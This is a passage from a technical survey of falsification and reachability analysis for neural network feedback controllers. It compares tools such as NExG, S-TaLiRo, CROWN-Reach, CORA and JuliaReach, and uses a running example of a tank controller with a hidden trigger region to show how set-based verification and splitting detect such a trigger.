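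NExG has two main settings, the share s of the remaining distance that each step tries to cover and the number p of steps between simulations. Goyal and colleagues mostly used s = 0.5 and p = 2. Suppose the target for the tank is a level of 6.5 m at update 6, and the search knows the exact inverse sensitivity. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. The run from 8.35 m is at 6.780 m at update 6, which is 0.280 m too high.
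2. Half of this distance is 0.140 m. Lowering the level at update 6 by that much requires a start that is 0.140 / 0.531 = 0.264 m lower.
3. The search takes a second step of the same size without simulating, which moves the start to 7.823 m.
4. A simulation from 7.823 m reaches 6.5 m at update 6.

A single correction is enough because the tank's normal behavior is linear. If a step takes the starting point outside the initial set, NExG moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

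On 20 systems with neural network controllers and up to six state variables, NExG needed 4 to 17 simulations on average, and its final distance to the target was 0.3 to 3.9 percent of the initial distance. NeuralExplorer used 10 to 30 simulations, and its final distance was 4 to 23 percent.

To falsify a safety requirement, NExG picks a target state in the unsafe set and tries to reach it at the time when its first run came closest to it. Goyal and colleagues compared this with S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool that uses robustness to guide random sampling of runs. The table shows averages over 250 attempts for each of six of the 20 systems, with the mean robustness of the final run in brackets.

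| System | State variables | S-TaLiRo, mean simulations | NExG, mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 (−0.01) | 3 (−0.01) |
| 5 | 3 | 39 (0.008) | 17 (−0.005) |
| 9 | 4 | 76 (0.005) | 22 (0.005) |
| 11 | 4 | 95 (0.031) | 3 (−0.016) |
| 17, cruise control with a 3-layer network | 6 | 150 (0.10) | 15 (−0.001) |
| 20, cruise control with a 10-layer network | 6 | 145 (0.14) | 34 (0.015) |

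NExG's mean robustness was negative on 17 of the 20 systems, and S-TaLiRo's was negative on 9. NExG was limited to 50 simulations per attempt, and S-TaLiRo to 100 or 150.

These figures exclude the training runs. For each system, NExG simulates 40 random starts and ten neighbors of each, 440 simulations in total. That is about three to four times S-TaLiRo's limit for a whole attempt. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair, but reply that the network learns a general property of the system, which is useful for any target. NExG is therefore attractive for many questions about one system, but S-TaLiRo needs fewer simulations for a single question.

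The benchmarks also suit NExG. The unsafe sets are small boxes, and S-TaLiRo's final runs mostly ended within 0.1 of them, so the distance to the unsafe set was a useful guide for the search.

Goyal and colleagues' proof that the search converges requires the relative error of the learned inverse sensitivity to be below η₁/η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are the smallest and largest factors by which the closed loop can change the gap between two runs by time t. Without the hidden command, both factors are 0.531 for the tank at update 6, so any error below 100 percent would meet this requirement. With the hidden command and edges 1 mm wide, η₂ is at least 1,595, so the error must be below about 0.03 percent. The networks in the experiments had mean relative errors of 4 to 17 percent. The proof also assumes that every start is permitted, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the search can fail badly on chaotic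 systems.

If NExG aims for 9.5 m in the tank, it ends up at the limit of 8.5 m, just like a search that follows robustness. NExG's training runs would be more useful, because 40 random starts would include a violating run about half the time. That chance would fall below 1 percent if the trigger region were 0.2 mm wide.

Goyal and colleagues also estimate how much of the reachable set their method can find. For system 1, they drew 200 random targets from a box around the states that the system seemed able to reach, and NExG hit 137 of them. Some of the rest may be unreachable, since the box is larger than the reachable set. A high score would not rule out a hidden trigger. Normal runs of the tank end between 2.34 and 6.86 m at update 6, and a search could hit every target in this range without reaching a level of 9.5 m.

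### Following the gradient of robustness

One moment of a run and one comparison in the formula usually determine the run's robustness. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this to calculate how to change a run so that its robustness falls. Let n be the direction in which the state at that moment would move away from the unsafe set fastest. Let S be the sensitivity matrix, which converts small changes in the start into changes in the state at that moment. Changing the start by

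−c Sᵀn,

where c is a small positive number, brings the run closer to the unsafe set. A similar formula gives a change to the input signal.

The formula only improves a run locally, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos combine it with simulated annealing to search more widely. Their method covers systems that switch between modes, such as a car changing gear, but it assumes that neighboring runs go through the same switches. A hidden command acts like another switch, so the gradient at a normal run only reflects differences among normal runs, and simulated annealing has to find the trigger by chance.

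In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018), Yaghoubi and Fainekos applied gradient-based search to a neural network controller. Researchers use the term "gray-box" in different ways. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) uses it for systems with a known plant and an unknown controller. It also describes an earlier usage, in which the system is unknown and the search approximates it with linear models as it runs.

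The test case was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. The search varies the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01, looking for an input that pushes the pressure outside the range 87 to 87.5 between seconds 30 and 35. Yaghoubi and Fainekos concluded that gradient-based local search was very useful for finding counterexamples when combined with a random sampler or a global optimizer. Ernst et al. (2020) report in *ARCH-COMP 2020* that S-TaLiRo's team chose this combination for the condenser under the free input rules and used a different optimizer everywhere else.

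Khandait and colleagues report that the 2026 competition tools (ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee and both entries of Ψ-TaLiRo) failed on this benchmark. ATheNA failed even though its hand-written score favored large swings in the steam flow after 29.5 seconds. None of these tools uses the controller network's gradients, so the results don't contradict the 2018 finding, but they show that the condenser is hard for black-box search. FReaK's success in 2025 shows that a tool can still succeed without the controller's gradients.

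Part-X also estimated what share of the condenser's possible inputs violates the requirement. Its upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, was 0.0027 percent under the fixed input rules and zero under the free ones. A bound of zero is not reliable, because Part-X also reported zero for the car-following requirement CC4 under the fixed rules, even though ForeSee found violations there in eight of ten attempts.

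### Rewarding new activity inside the network

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) tested four falsification algorithms on systems with neural network controllers, with 30 attempts per problem. The algorithms failed on several systems, and none was best on every system. The study recommended developing testing methods that take the network into account.

One such method rewards a search for causing activity in the network that earlier runs did not cause. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that a set of tests has activated. Since a controller runs over time, *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, a conference abstract, proposes criteria based on three features:

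- a unit is active at some time during the run;
- a unit stays active for a given duration;
- a unit's activation changes over time.

In preliminary experiments on adaptive cruise control, taking coverage into account raised the share of falsification attempts that succeeded. *FalsifAI*, the full paper from 2022, presents a falsification tool built on coverage criteria. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the tool has two loops. The outer loop keeps a queue of input signals and prioritizes those that increase coverage. The inner loop searches near a promising signal for others with lower robustness. A signal that doesn't lower robustness can still stay in the queue if it increases coverage.

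The evidence that information from inside the network improves the search comes mainly from FalsifAI's developers. Nobody entered FalsifAI in the 2026 competition, although three of its developers took part with ForeSee, which does not use this information.

Coverage can help find a hidden trigger, depending on how the network computes the hidden command. Suppose the tank's controller has a unit that is active only when the level is within 1 cm of 7.01 m, and later layers turn its output into the hidden command. Normal runs never activate this unit, so a coverage goal keeps the search going after robustness has stopped improving. But the hidden command lifts the level out of the trigger region at the next update, so a criterion that requires the unit to stay active for more than one update would never count it.

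Counting active units still gives the search no direction, because every run that misses the trigger region gets the same score. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum keeps changing while the output stays at zero, so it can guide the search. In the tank, it could be 0.01 m minus the distance between the level and 7.01 m, so the sum increases as the level approaches the trigger region.

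In the run from 8.35 m, this sum is largest at update 5, when the level is 6.978 m, or 3.2 cm too low. Five updates multiply a difference in starting level by 0.590, so the start has to be 5.4 cm higher. A run from 8.404 m then reaches 7.01 m at update 5 and 9.51 m at update 6. A search that combines activations with sensitivity would find the violation with a single correction. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing* suggests a similar step as future work for classifier networks, which is to steer the inputs toward the boundary where the network switches to a harmful output.

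However, a network can produce the hidden command without any silent unit. For example, four ReLU units could have thresholds of 6.999, 7.000, 7.020 and 7.021 m, with each unit outputting the amount by which the level exceeds its threshold. The next layer adds the outputs of the units at 6.999 and 7.021 m, subtracts the other two, and multiplies the result by 27,000. Above 7.021 m, all four units are active and their contributions cancel exactly. Between 7.000 and 7.020 m, only the lower two are active, and the result is 0.001 × 27,000 = 27. Added to the normal command of about −2, this gives the hidden command of about 25.

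In the normal run from 8.5 m, all four units are active from update 0 to update 5 and inactive at update 6. A search that checks separately whether each unit has been both active and inactive would therefore reach full coverage after this one harmless run. Checking which units are active together would help, because the lower two are active without the upper two only in the trigger region. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so no search can cover them all, and most of the new ones it finds may be harmless.

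## Carrying whole sets of states through the network and the plant

A simulation follows one state at a time, so a search finds a trigger region only if one of its runs lands there. Reachability analysis carries a whole set of states through the closed loop, one control period at a time. It needs equations for the plant as well as the network's weights, so a simulator alone is not enough.

### One control period

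Let X be a set that contains every possible state at some update. The analysis then takes four steps:

1. Bound the network by computing a set U that contains the command for every state in X.
2. Enclose the plant's motion by computing a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the period, starting anywhere in X under any command in U.
3. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe set.
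4. Keep the states that are possible at the end of the period as the new X, and start again.

Suppose the tank starts between 8.0 and 8.1 m. The normal command, 5 − x, then lies between −3.1 and −3.0, and one period changes the level by a tenth of the command. Combining the lowest level with the lowest command gives 7.69 m at the end of the period, and combining the highest level with the highest command gives 7.80 m. During the period, the level stays between 7.69 and 8.10 m, so it can't reach 9 m. The actual levels at the end lie between 7.70 and 7.79 m, so the enclosure from 7.69 to 7.80 m is 2 cm too wide.

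Step 2 has to cover the whole period because a state could enter the unsafe set after one update and leave it before the next. A set that covers a stretch of time is wider than a set for a single moment, which matters when the system is required to reach a target. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, a small vehicle has to reach a target area within 10 seconds, and simulated runs get there only at the last moment. JuliaReach's developers therefore evaluated the enclosure at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the last time step, which gave a tighter set.

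### Bounding the network's commands

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to give each unit a lower and an upper limit and pass these limits from layer to layer. This interval method ignores that all units respond to the same state.

The contributions of the previous section's four ReLU units, with thresholds at 6.999, 7.000, 7.020 and 7.021 m, cancel at levels above the trigger region. For levels between 7.034 and 7.100 m, the interval method adds the highest outputs of the two added units, 0.101 and 0.079, and subtracts the lowest outputs of the two subtracted ones, 0.034 and 0.014. The result is 0.132, or 3,564 after the next layer multiplies it by 27,000. No level can produce this combination, because the level would have to be 7.100 m for two of the units and 7.034 m for the other two.

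Linear bounds avoid this problem by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from ℓ to u. If ℓ is at least 0, the output is exactly z, and if u is at most 0, it is exactly 0. If the range includes both signs, the unit is unstable, and its output lies

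- below the line u/(u − ℓ) × (z − ℓ), which joins the two ends of the ReLU curve;
- above the line αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

For the unit with its threshold at 6.999 m, levels between 6.968 and 7.034 m include the trigger region and give an input z from −0.031 to 0.035. The upper line is 0.035/0.066 × (z + 0.031), or about 0.530 × (z + 0.031). At z = 0 the unit's output is 0, but the line is at 0.0164. The next layer multiplies this gap by 27,000, to about 444.

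CROWN starts from the command and works backward through the network. To find an upper limit on the command, it replaces each ReLU output that the next layer adds with the upper line, and each one that the next layer subtracts with the lower line. After the last substitution, the limit is a linear formula in the state alone, so its highest value over X is easy to find. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of an ordinary gradient calculation. The ranges ℓ and u must be computed before these substitutions, and the tool can find them by applying the same procedure to the part of the network that leads to each unit.

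Zonotopes can represent the set of states as it passes through the network. A zonotope is a center point plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. The levels from 6.968 to 7.034 m can be written as 7.001 + 0.033a, where a is such a factor. Every unit's input is then a formula in the same a, so terms in a can cancel in later layers. Each unstable ReLU unit adds a new factor for its approximation error.

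Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the factors. For example, the points (a, a²) form an arc, and an ordinary zonotope containing that arc must also include the space inside it, because zonotopes are convex. Curved sets suit networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, because a tool can enclose each function with a polynomial plus an error term.

Star sets put linear constraints on the factors, so a tool can cut a star set in two where a ReLU unit switches on and continue with both pieces without approximation. The number of pieces can double with every unstable unit, but only five of the 16 on/off combinations of the tank's four units occur.

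The table shows the range that each method gives for the four units' joint contribution to the command.

| Method | Levels 6.968 to 7.034 m | Levels 7.034 to 7.100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1,296 to 1,296 | −3,564 to 3,564 |
| Zonotopes | −726 to 743 | 0 |
| Linear bounds with the best α | −609 to 628 | 0 |
| Star sets without approximation | 0 to 27 | 0 |

Away from the trigger region, every method except intervals gives the exact answer, because no unit is unstable there. Around the trigger region, only the exact star sets come close to the true range. A bound of 628 would put the tank's next level at almost 70 m. The tank controller's weights are extreme, but for any network, a loose bound can cause a false alarm and can't cause the analysis to miss a hidden command.

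### Keeping the command tied to the state

The enclosure for the tank's first period was too wide, even though the range of commands was exact, because the calculation did not account for high levels always coming with low commands. This also caused the tank's "unknown" verdict in the first section.

In the notation of zonotopes, the starting level is 8.05 + 0.05a and the command is −3.05 − 0.05a, with the same factor a in both. The next level is

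8.05 + 0.05a + 0.1 × (−3.05 − 0.05a) = 7.745 + 0.045a,

which is exactly 7.70 to 7.79 m. If the command instead had a separate factor b, the result would be 7.745 + 0.05a − 0.005b, or 7.69 to 7.80 m. Each update would then multiply the width of the set by 1.1 instead of 0.9.

This difference can change the result of the analysis. Suppose the tank starts between 8.10 and 8.20 m. If the analysis tracks how the command depends on the level, the level after four updates lies between 7.034 and 7.100 m. This interval is above the trigger region, and the next update takes it below the region, so all these starts are safe. If the analysis treats command and level as unrelated, the interval after four updates is 6.993 to 7.140 m. This interval contains the trigger region, so the next enclosure reaches 9.64 m and the analysis raises a false alarm.

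Linear bounds can preserve the connection between state and command because they express the limits on the command as formulas in the state. Li and colleagues go further by treating the network and plant as a single function from the current state to the next and bounding that function as a whole. This works directly for plants that move in discrete steps.

With several state variables, the analysis can also lose the relationships between their values. The simplest set to store is a box, with a separate range for each variable. If one period turns a square set by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original, and the added corners go into the next period as if they were possible states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete analysis, which forms a new box after every step, from symbolic analysis, which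 encodes several steps together and bounds only the result. Concrete analysis can be coarse, while symbolic analysis keeps these relationships across the steps but has to solve larger problems.

### Enclosing the plant's motion

For most plants, the motion has no known exact formula. A Taylor model encloses the motion with a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

The competition's single pendulum, for example, starts at an angle θ between 1.0 and 1.175, and gravity acts on it through sin θ. Over this range, sin θ equals 0.885 + 0.465 × (θ − 1.0875) with an error of at most 0.004. A plain interval would give only the bounds 0.841 and 0.923. The polynomial's error is about a twentieth of the width of that interval because the polynomial tracks how sin θ changes with θ. Halving the range of angles would reduce the error to about a quarter.

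To follow the motion over a period, a tool expands the plant's state in powers of the elapsed time and the starting state. It cuts off the expansion at a chosen order in each and adds an interval to bound the remaining terms. JuliaReach lets users set the two orders separately. Where Sasaki and colleagues list the settings for the 2026 competition, JuliaReach's developers used third or fifth order in time but only first order in the state.

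Interval embedding replaces the plant with a larger system whose state consists of a lower and an upper limit for each variable. These limits define a box. Each lower limit changes at the lowest rate possible for any state on that face of the box, and each upper limit at the highest. One simulation of this larger system bounds all runs of the original. A plant with six state variables needs only twelve equations, so the calculation is very fast, but the basic form can only produce boxes.

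### How the tools combine these methods

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition for closed loops with neural network controllers. NNV, the main tool that uses star sets, took part in 2025, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

| Tool | Bounding the network | Enclosing the plant | Proofs / violations / unknown, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
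| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Its own methods for linear and nonlinear plants | 14 / 7 / 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models | 14 / 7 / 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | 11 / 4 / 2 |
| immrax | Linear bounds | Embedding with boxes or polytopes | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| NNV | Star sets, exact or approximate | CORA's methods, for nonlinear plants | Did not take part |

The tools attempted different lists of problems, so the counts can't be used to rank them. CORA's 14 proofs include the cart-pole problem with its reduced initial set. For immrax, the competition report's table lists the attitude control benchmark as violated, but the report's text describes it as verified.

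CROWN-Reach inserts the linear formulas for the command into the Taylor models of the plant, which preserves the command's dependence on the state. It bounds the network on a GPU and calculates the Taylor models on CPUs. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the network scores nine possible instructions to the pilot, and the system chooses the one with the highest score. Bounds on the scores are not enough in this benchmark, so CROWN-Reach checks at every step that the same instruction has the highest score for all states in the set.

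The TORA benchmark shows how much the method for bounding the network can matter. The controller steadies a cart on a spring by moving a swinging weight that the cart carries. With a ReLU controller, all three tools that attempted the 20-second problem proved it safe. JuliaReach had trouble with the approximation error, so its developers divided the initial set into 240 boxes, and the proof took 66 seconds. CROWN-Reach used 12 pieces and took 3 seconds, and CORA took 9 seconds. The set representations explain only part of the difference, since the tools use different programming languages and some do more of the work in parallel.

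The way a network is trained also affects how tight the bounds are. In a benchmark where a robot drives around an obstacle, the organizers provided one controller with standard training and one trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the standard controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

When analyzing a network alone, NNV's exact mode can construct the complete set of inputs for which the network violates a property, as well as determine whether any exist. If an engineer used it to find the levels at which the tank's network commands more than 20, the result would be 6.9998 to 7.0202 m, which is the trigger region plus part of its edges. But the engineer has to choose the right property to check, and the result doesn't show whether the closed loop ever reaches those levels.

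Because immrax assumes continuous feedback, its results can differ from those of the other tools. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, but immrax found a run that violates it.

In the tank, the difference goes the other way and is more dangerous. If the controller reacted continuously, a falling level would reach the upper edge of the trigger region, where the hidden command begins to push it up again. The level would settle at about 7.021 m, well below 9 m. A correct proof that the continuous tank is safe would therefore not apply to the tank that updates its command once per period, where the level can exceed the limit.

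### Set representations proposed in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 address the growth of the set description or the size of the error terms.

Exact star sets can split into very many pieces. A hybrid zonotope describes many pieces at once by adding factors that can only be −1 or 1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes for recurrent controllers, which carry information from one update to the next. The exact description grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLU units, which depends on the sizes of the initial set and the network and on the number of updates. Replacing every unstable unit with straight-line bounds stops this growth but makes the sets much too large, so the method also uses CROWN to tighten them.

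Taylor models have a similar problem, because the number of polynomial terms rises steeply with the number of variables and the order. With 12 state variables and third order, each polynomial can have up to 455 terms. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) keeps only the linear terms, or adds products of time and state. The description then always has the same shape and grows only with the square of the number of variables, which suits graphics processors. The interval must cover everything the shorter polynomial leaves out, so the error term is larger wherever the plant curves strongly.

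*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the center of the set, while a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole set. For example, on the range from −4 to 4, a degree-10 Taylor polynomial approximates the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, with an error of up to 3.46. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.00044.

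In a sigmoid σ(x/τ), a smaller τ means a sharper switch. Xie and Alanwar prove that no Taylor polynomial, whatever its degree, gives a tight bound on a set that is centered on the switch and extends more than πτ to either side. The edge of a hidden trigger is such a switch. If a sigmoid produced the tank's hidden command and rose from 1 to 99 percent within 1 mm, τ would be about 0.11 mm, and Taylor polynomials would fail on sets that extend more than about 0.34 mm from the edge. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, although they need a higher degree for wider sets.

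The gain in complete closed loops was much smaller. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed initial sets 5 to 67 percent wider in systems with sigmoid or tanh networks. They made no difference for plants with polynomial equations or in a closed loop with a ReLU controller. Xie and Alanwar attribute the small gain mostly to the limited number of terms in the set representation, which affects both kinds of polynomial equally.

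Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose activation functions with quadratic inequalities instead of straight lines. They fit each inequality to sampled points and then prove that it holds along the entire curve. Without the proof, the inequality could fail between samples, so the enclosure would not be guaranteed. Their method covers only the network, so an analyst would still have to connect it to a plant.

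### What an enclosure proves

The initial X contains every permitted starting state. If X contains every possible state at one update, and the bounds on the network and the plant leave nothing out, then the new X contains every possible state at the next update. So if none of the sets up to the horizon overlaps the unsafe set, no run can enter it within that time. Engineers call a method with this guarantee sound.

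If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the system may still be safe, because the enclosure may be too loose. Xie and Alanwar tested six cases in which the state had to stay within fixed limits for 100 steps and end up near its target. They saw no violations in 50,000 simulated runs. They could prove that the requirements held in none of the cases with interval arithmetic, three with Taylor polynomials, and five with Chebyshev polynomials. For the remaining case, a pendulum, the only evidence of safety comes from simulation.

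In the competition, CORA could not decide one of the two double-pendulum problems, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved its controller safe. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, CORA and CROWN-Reach succeeded, but JuliaReach's enclosure was too loose.

A proof covers only the model the analyst wrote down, with its equations, control period and permitted inputs. Xie and Alanwar prove results for a formula that advances the plant from one step to the next. They explain that covering the continuous motion would take two more error terms, one for the formula's inaccuracy and one for the moments between steps. The software also has to be correct. Xie and Alanwar compared every certified run with 200,000 random samples and found none outside the enclosure. This test can reveal programming errors but can't rule them out.

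### An alarm in the tank

Return to the tank that starts between 8.0 and 8.1 m, now with an analysis that keeps the command tied to the level as long as the normal command applies. The table compares its enclosure with two test runs from the ends of the interval (levels in meters):

| Update | Enclosure | Run from 8.0 | Run from 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.000 to 8.100 | 8.000 | 8.100 |
| 1 | 7.700 to 7.790 | 7.700 | 7.790 |
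| 2 | 7.430 to 7.511 | 7.430 | 7.511 |
| 3 | 7.187 to 7.260 | 7.187 | 7.260 |
| 4 | 6.968 to 7.034 | 6.968 | 7.034 |
| 5 | 6.765 to 9.534 | 6.771 | 6.831 |

The enclosure is exact for four updates. The fourth interval contains the whole trigger region, from 7.00 to 7.02 m, so the possible commands range from −2.034 to 25 even with an exact bound on the network. Adding a tenth of the highest command to the highest level gives 9.534 m, which is in the unsafe set, so the analysis raises an alarm.

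Both test runs are safe. One passes below the trigger region at update 4, the other passes above it, and both continue to fall toward 5 m. An engineer who tested only the two extreme starting levels and assumed the levels in between behave similarly would miss the hidden command.

The alarm does not depend on the width of the trigger region. If the region were 0.2 mm wide instead of 2 cm, the fourth interval would still contain it, the highest possible command would still be 25, and the fifth enclosure would still reach 9.534 m. A random search, however, would probably miss a region that narrow.

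The alarm doesn't include a starting level that an engineer could simulate. It also looks just like the false alarm for starts between 8.10 and 8.20 m, which was caused only by a loose calculation. To tell the two apart, an analyst can divide the interval and repeat the analysis on each part. Only starts between 8.048 and 8.079 m lead to the hidden command at update 4, and the enclosure doesn't show where in the interval they lie.

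## From an unresolved region to a concrete failure

The alarm for the tank that starts between 8.0 and 8.1 m does not show whether any of these starts is dangerous. An analyst can find out by splitting the interval or by calculating backward from the unsafe set to the starts that lead there.

### Dividing the initial set

Splitting means dividing the initial set into pieces and repeating the analysis on each one. If every piece turns out safe, so is the whole set, because the pieces cover it. If some pieces remain unclear, the analyst divides only those again. Dividing the tank's interval at 8.04 and 8.08 m gives three pieces (levels in meters):

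| Starting levels | Enclosure at update 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 to 8.04 | 6.968 to 6.995 | Safe, below the trigger region |
| 8.04 to 8.08 | 6.995 to 7.021 | Unknown, contains the trigger region |
| 8.08 to 8.10 | 7.021 to 7.034 | Safe, above the trigger region |

The outer pieces are safe over any horizon because all their levels are below the trigger region by update 5 and keep falling toward 5 m.

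Halving the middle piece twice gives four pieces of 1 cm each. For starts from 8.05 to 8.07 m, the enclosure at update 4 runs from 7.001 to 7.014 m, entirely inside the trigger region. The controller commands 25 at all of these levels, so the next enclosure, from 9.501 to 9.514 m, lies entirely in the unsafe set. This proves that every start from 8.05 to 8.07 m leads to a violation and can serve as a counterexample.

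The pieces on either side contain both safe and dangerous starting levels, because the dangerous levels run from 8.048 to 8.079 m. Further halving always leaves one undecided piece at each edge of this range, but after ten more rounds these two pieces together are only 0.02 mm wide.

Splitting also removes false alarms. The previous section described one for starts between 8.10 and 8.20 m, which arose because the analysis treated command and level as unrelated. The same loose method proves the upper half of this interval safe. When the lower half is split again, the method proves both pieces safe, so three pieces are enough for the whole interval.

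Splitting needs only slightly more computation when the trigger region is narrower. If the region were 0.2 mm wide, the dangerous starts between 8.0 and 8.1 m would cover about 0.3 mm, and a random search of this interval would need about 330 simulations on average. As long as the pieces are wider than 0.3 mm, at most two of them contain dangerous starts, so each round of halving takes at most four set computations. After nine rounds, the pieces are about 0.2 mm wide, and simulating from the middle of every remaining piece is certain to find a violation. The procedure takes fewer than 40 set computations. Halving the trigger's width again would add one round of splitting and double the number of simulations the random search needs. This comparison holds for a single state variable.

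### The cost of splitting in the 2026 competition

The table shows three problems from the competition for neural network controllers, as Sasaki and colleagues report them. A dash means they give no number of pieces.

| Problem | Tool | Pieces | Time (s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 640 | 135 | Safe |
| | CORA | – | 412 | Safe |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | CROWN-Reach | 25 | 22 | Safe |
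| | CORA | – | 2.3 | Safe |
| Double pendulum, first controller | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 | Safe |
| | JuliaReach | 72 | 825 | Safe |
| | CORA | – | 5.6 | Unknown |

In the navigation problem, a robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each coordinate. It must avoid a square obstacle for 6 seconds and end in a goal region. Its starting angle and speed are known exactly, so CROWN-Reach divided only the two coordinates, into 40 × 16 pieces for the standard controller and 5 × 5 for the one trained on sets of states. CORA could verify the standard controller only by splitting recursively, dividing again wherever the proof failed.

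Training on sets makes verification easier, but someone who wants to hide a trigger has no reason to train that way.

The double pendulum has two links and four state variables, which all start between 1.0 and 1.3 and must stay between −1.7 and 2 for 1 second. CROWN-Reach divided the two angles most finely, into five parts each, while JuliaReach divided the speed of the second link most finely, into six parts. JuliaReach needed a third as many pieces, but each took about 11 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for CROWN-Reach, which works on pieces in parallel. Software also affects the running time. JuliaReach took 40 minutes on the same problem in 2025, before its developers reworked its libraries.

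If some parts of the initial set remain unresolved, the proofs for the others still hold. JuliaReach could not prove the spacecraft docking benchmark safe for the full initial set, but it succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting speeds along both axes, which left a quarter of the set. The benchmark's speed limit depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The margins are also tiny. At the closest permitted starting distance, the fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a slightly loose enclosure crosses the limit almost immediately.

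### Confirming a violating run

A single violating run makes a proof of safety impossible, so it helps to look for one before splitting. CORA simulates random runs, CROWN-Reach includes a sampling-based search, and JuliaReach's developers choose a starting point for each problem.

For the second double-pendulum controller, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both started from the corner of the initial set where all four variables are 1.3. JuliaReach found a violation within 18 control periods, using 0.4 seconds of computation. The organizers call this controller the "more robust" one, but its requirement is also stricter, with limits of −1.5 and 1.5. JuliaReach also found a violation in the airplane benchmark within seven control periods, starting from the highest corner of the initial set.

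JuliaReach, like CORA, confirms a simulated violation with a set computation. Both tools enclose the run from the chosen starting state, which is much easier than enclosing the runs from a large set of starting states. The enclosure proves a violation only if it lies entirely outside the permitted states at some moment. If it lies only partly outside, the true state could still be permitted.

Suppose a simulation of the tank from 8.06 m ends at 9.508 m, and the analyst wants to allow for an error of 1 mm in the starting level. The enclosure for starts from 8.059 to 8.061 m runs from 7.007 to 7.008 m at update 4 and from 9.507 to 9.508 m at update 5, which confirms the violation. The same check cannot confirm a violation for a start at 8.0485 m, which is just inside the dangerous band. With the 1 mm allowance, the enclosure at update 4 spans the trigger region's lower edge, so the next enclosure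 includes both safe and unsafe levels.

Simulating from the corners, which found violations in the competition, would not find one for the tank. Runs from 8.0 and 8.1 m are safe, and so are runs from the cuts at 8.04 and 8.08 m. The violation appears in a simulation from 8.06 m, the middle of the unresolved piece.

### Working backward from the unsafe set

Forward analysis has to start again whenever the initial set changes. An analyst can instead start from the unsafe set and calculate which states lead to it. The unsafe set's preimage for a given number of updates contains every state that the closed loop takes into the unsafe set after that many updates. The backward reachable set is the union of these preimages up to the horizon.

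In the tank, the only safe levels from which the next update leads to 9 m or more are those in the trigger region. The normal command takes a level x to 0.9x + 0.5, so a level y comes from (y − 0.5)/0.9. Applying this formula repeatedly to the edges of the trigger region gives seven bands, including the region itself, before the levels exceed 9 m:

| Updates before the hidden command | Starting levels (m) | Width (cm) |
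|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.000 to 7.020 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.222 to 7.244 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7.469 to 7.494 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.743 to 7.771 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8.048 to 8.079 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.387 to 8.421 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 8.763 to 8.801 | 3.8 |

The bands together cover 0.196 m, or 2.2 percent of the starting range from 0 to 9 m, while the trigger region alone covers 0.22 percent. A random start is therefore about ten times as likely to lead to the hidden command as to lie in the trigger region. Each band is wider than the one before because the normal command brings levels closer together, so a wider range of starts later passes through the same 2 cm.

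The table also shows whether any initial set is safe. Starts between 0 and 6 m are safe because that range overlaps no band. Between 8.0 and 8.1 m, only starts from 8.048 to 8.079 m are unsafe, and splitting had to narrow the range down to this band step by step.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) is one of several papers that recommend working backward from the obstacle to check that a controller avoids it. It proves safety by showing that the initial set does not overlap the states that lead to the obstacle. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starts and on the right from others. In a forward analysis, a single convex enclosure of its possible positions would include the obstacle and cause a false alarm, even if no start leads to a collision.

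### Preimages of a neural network

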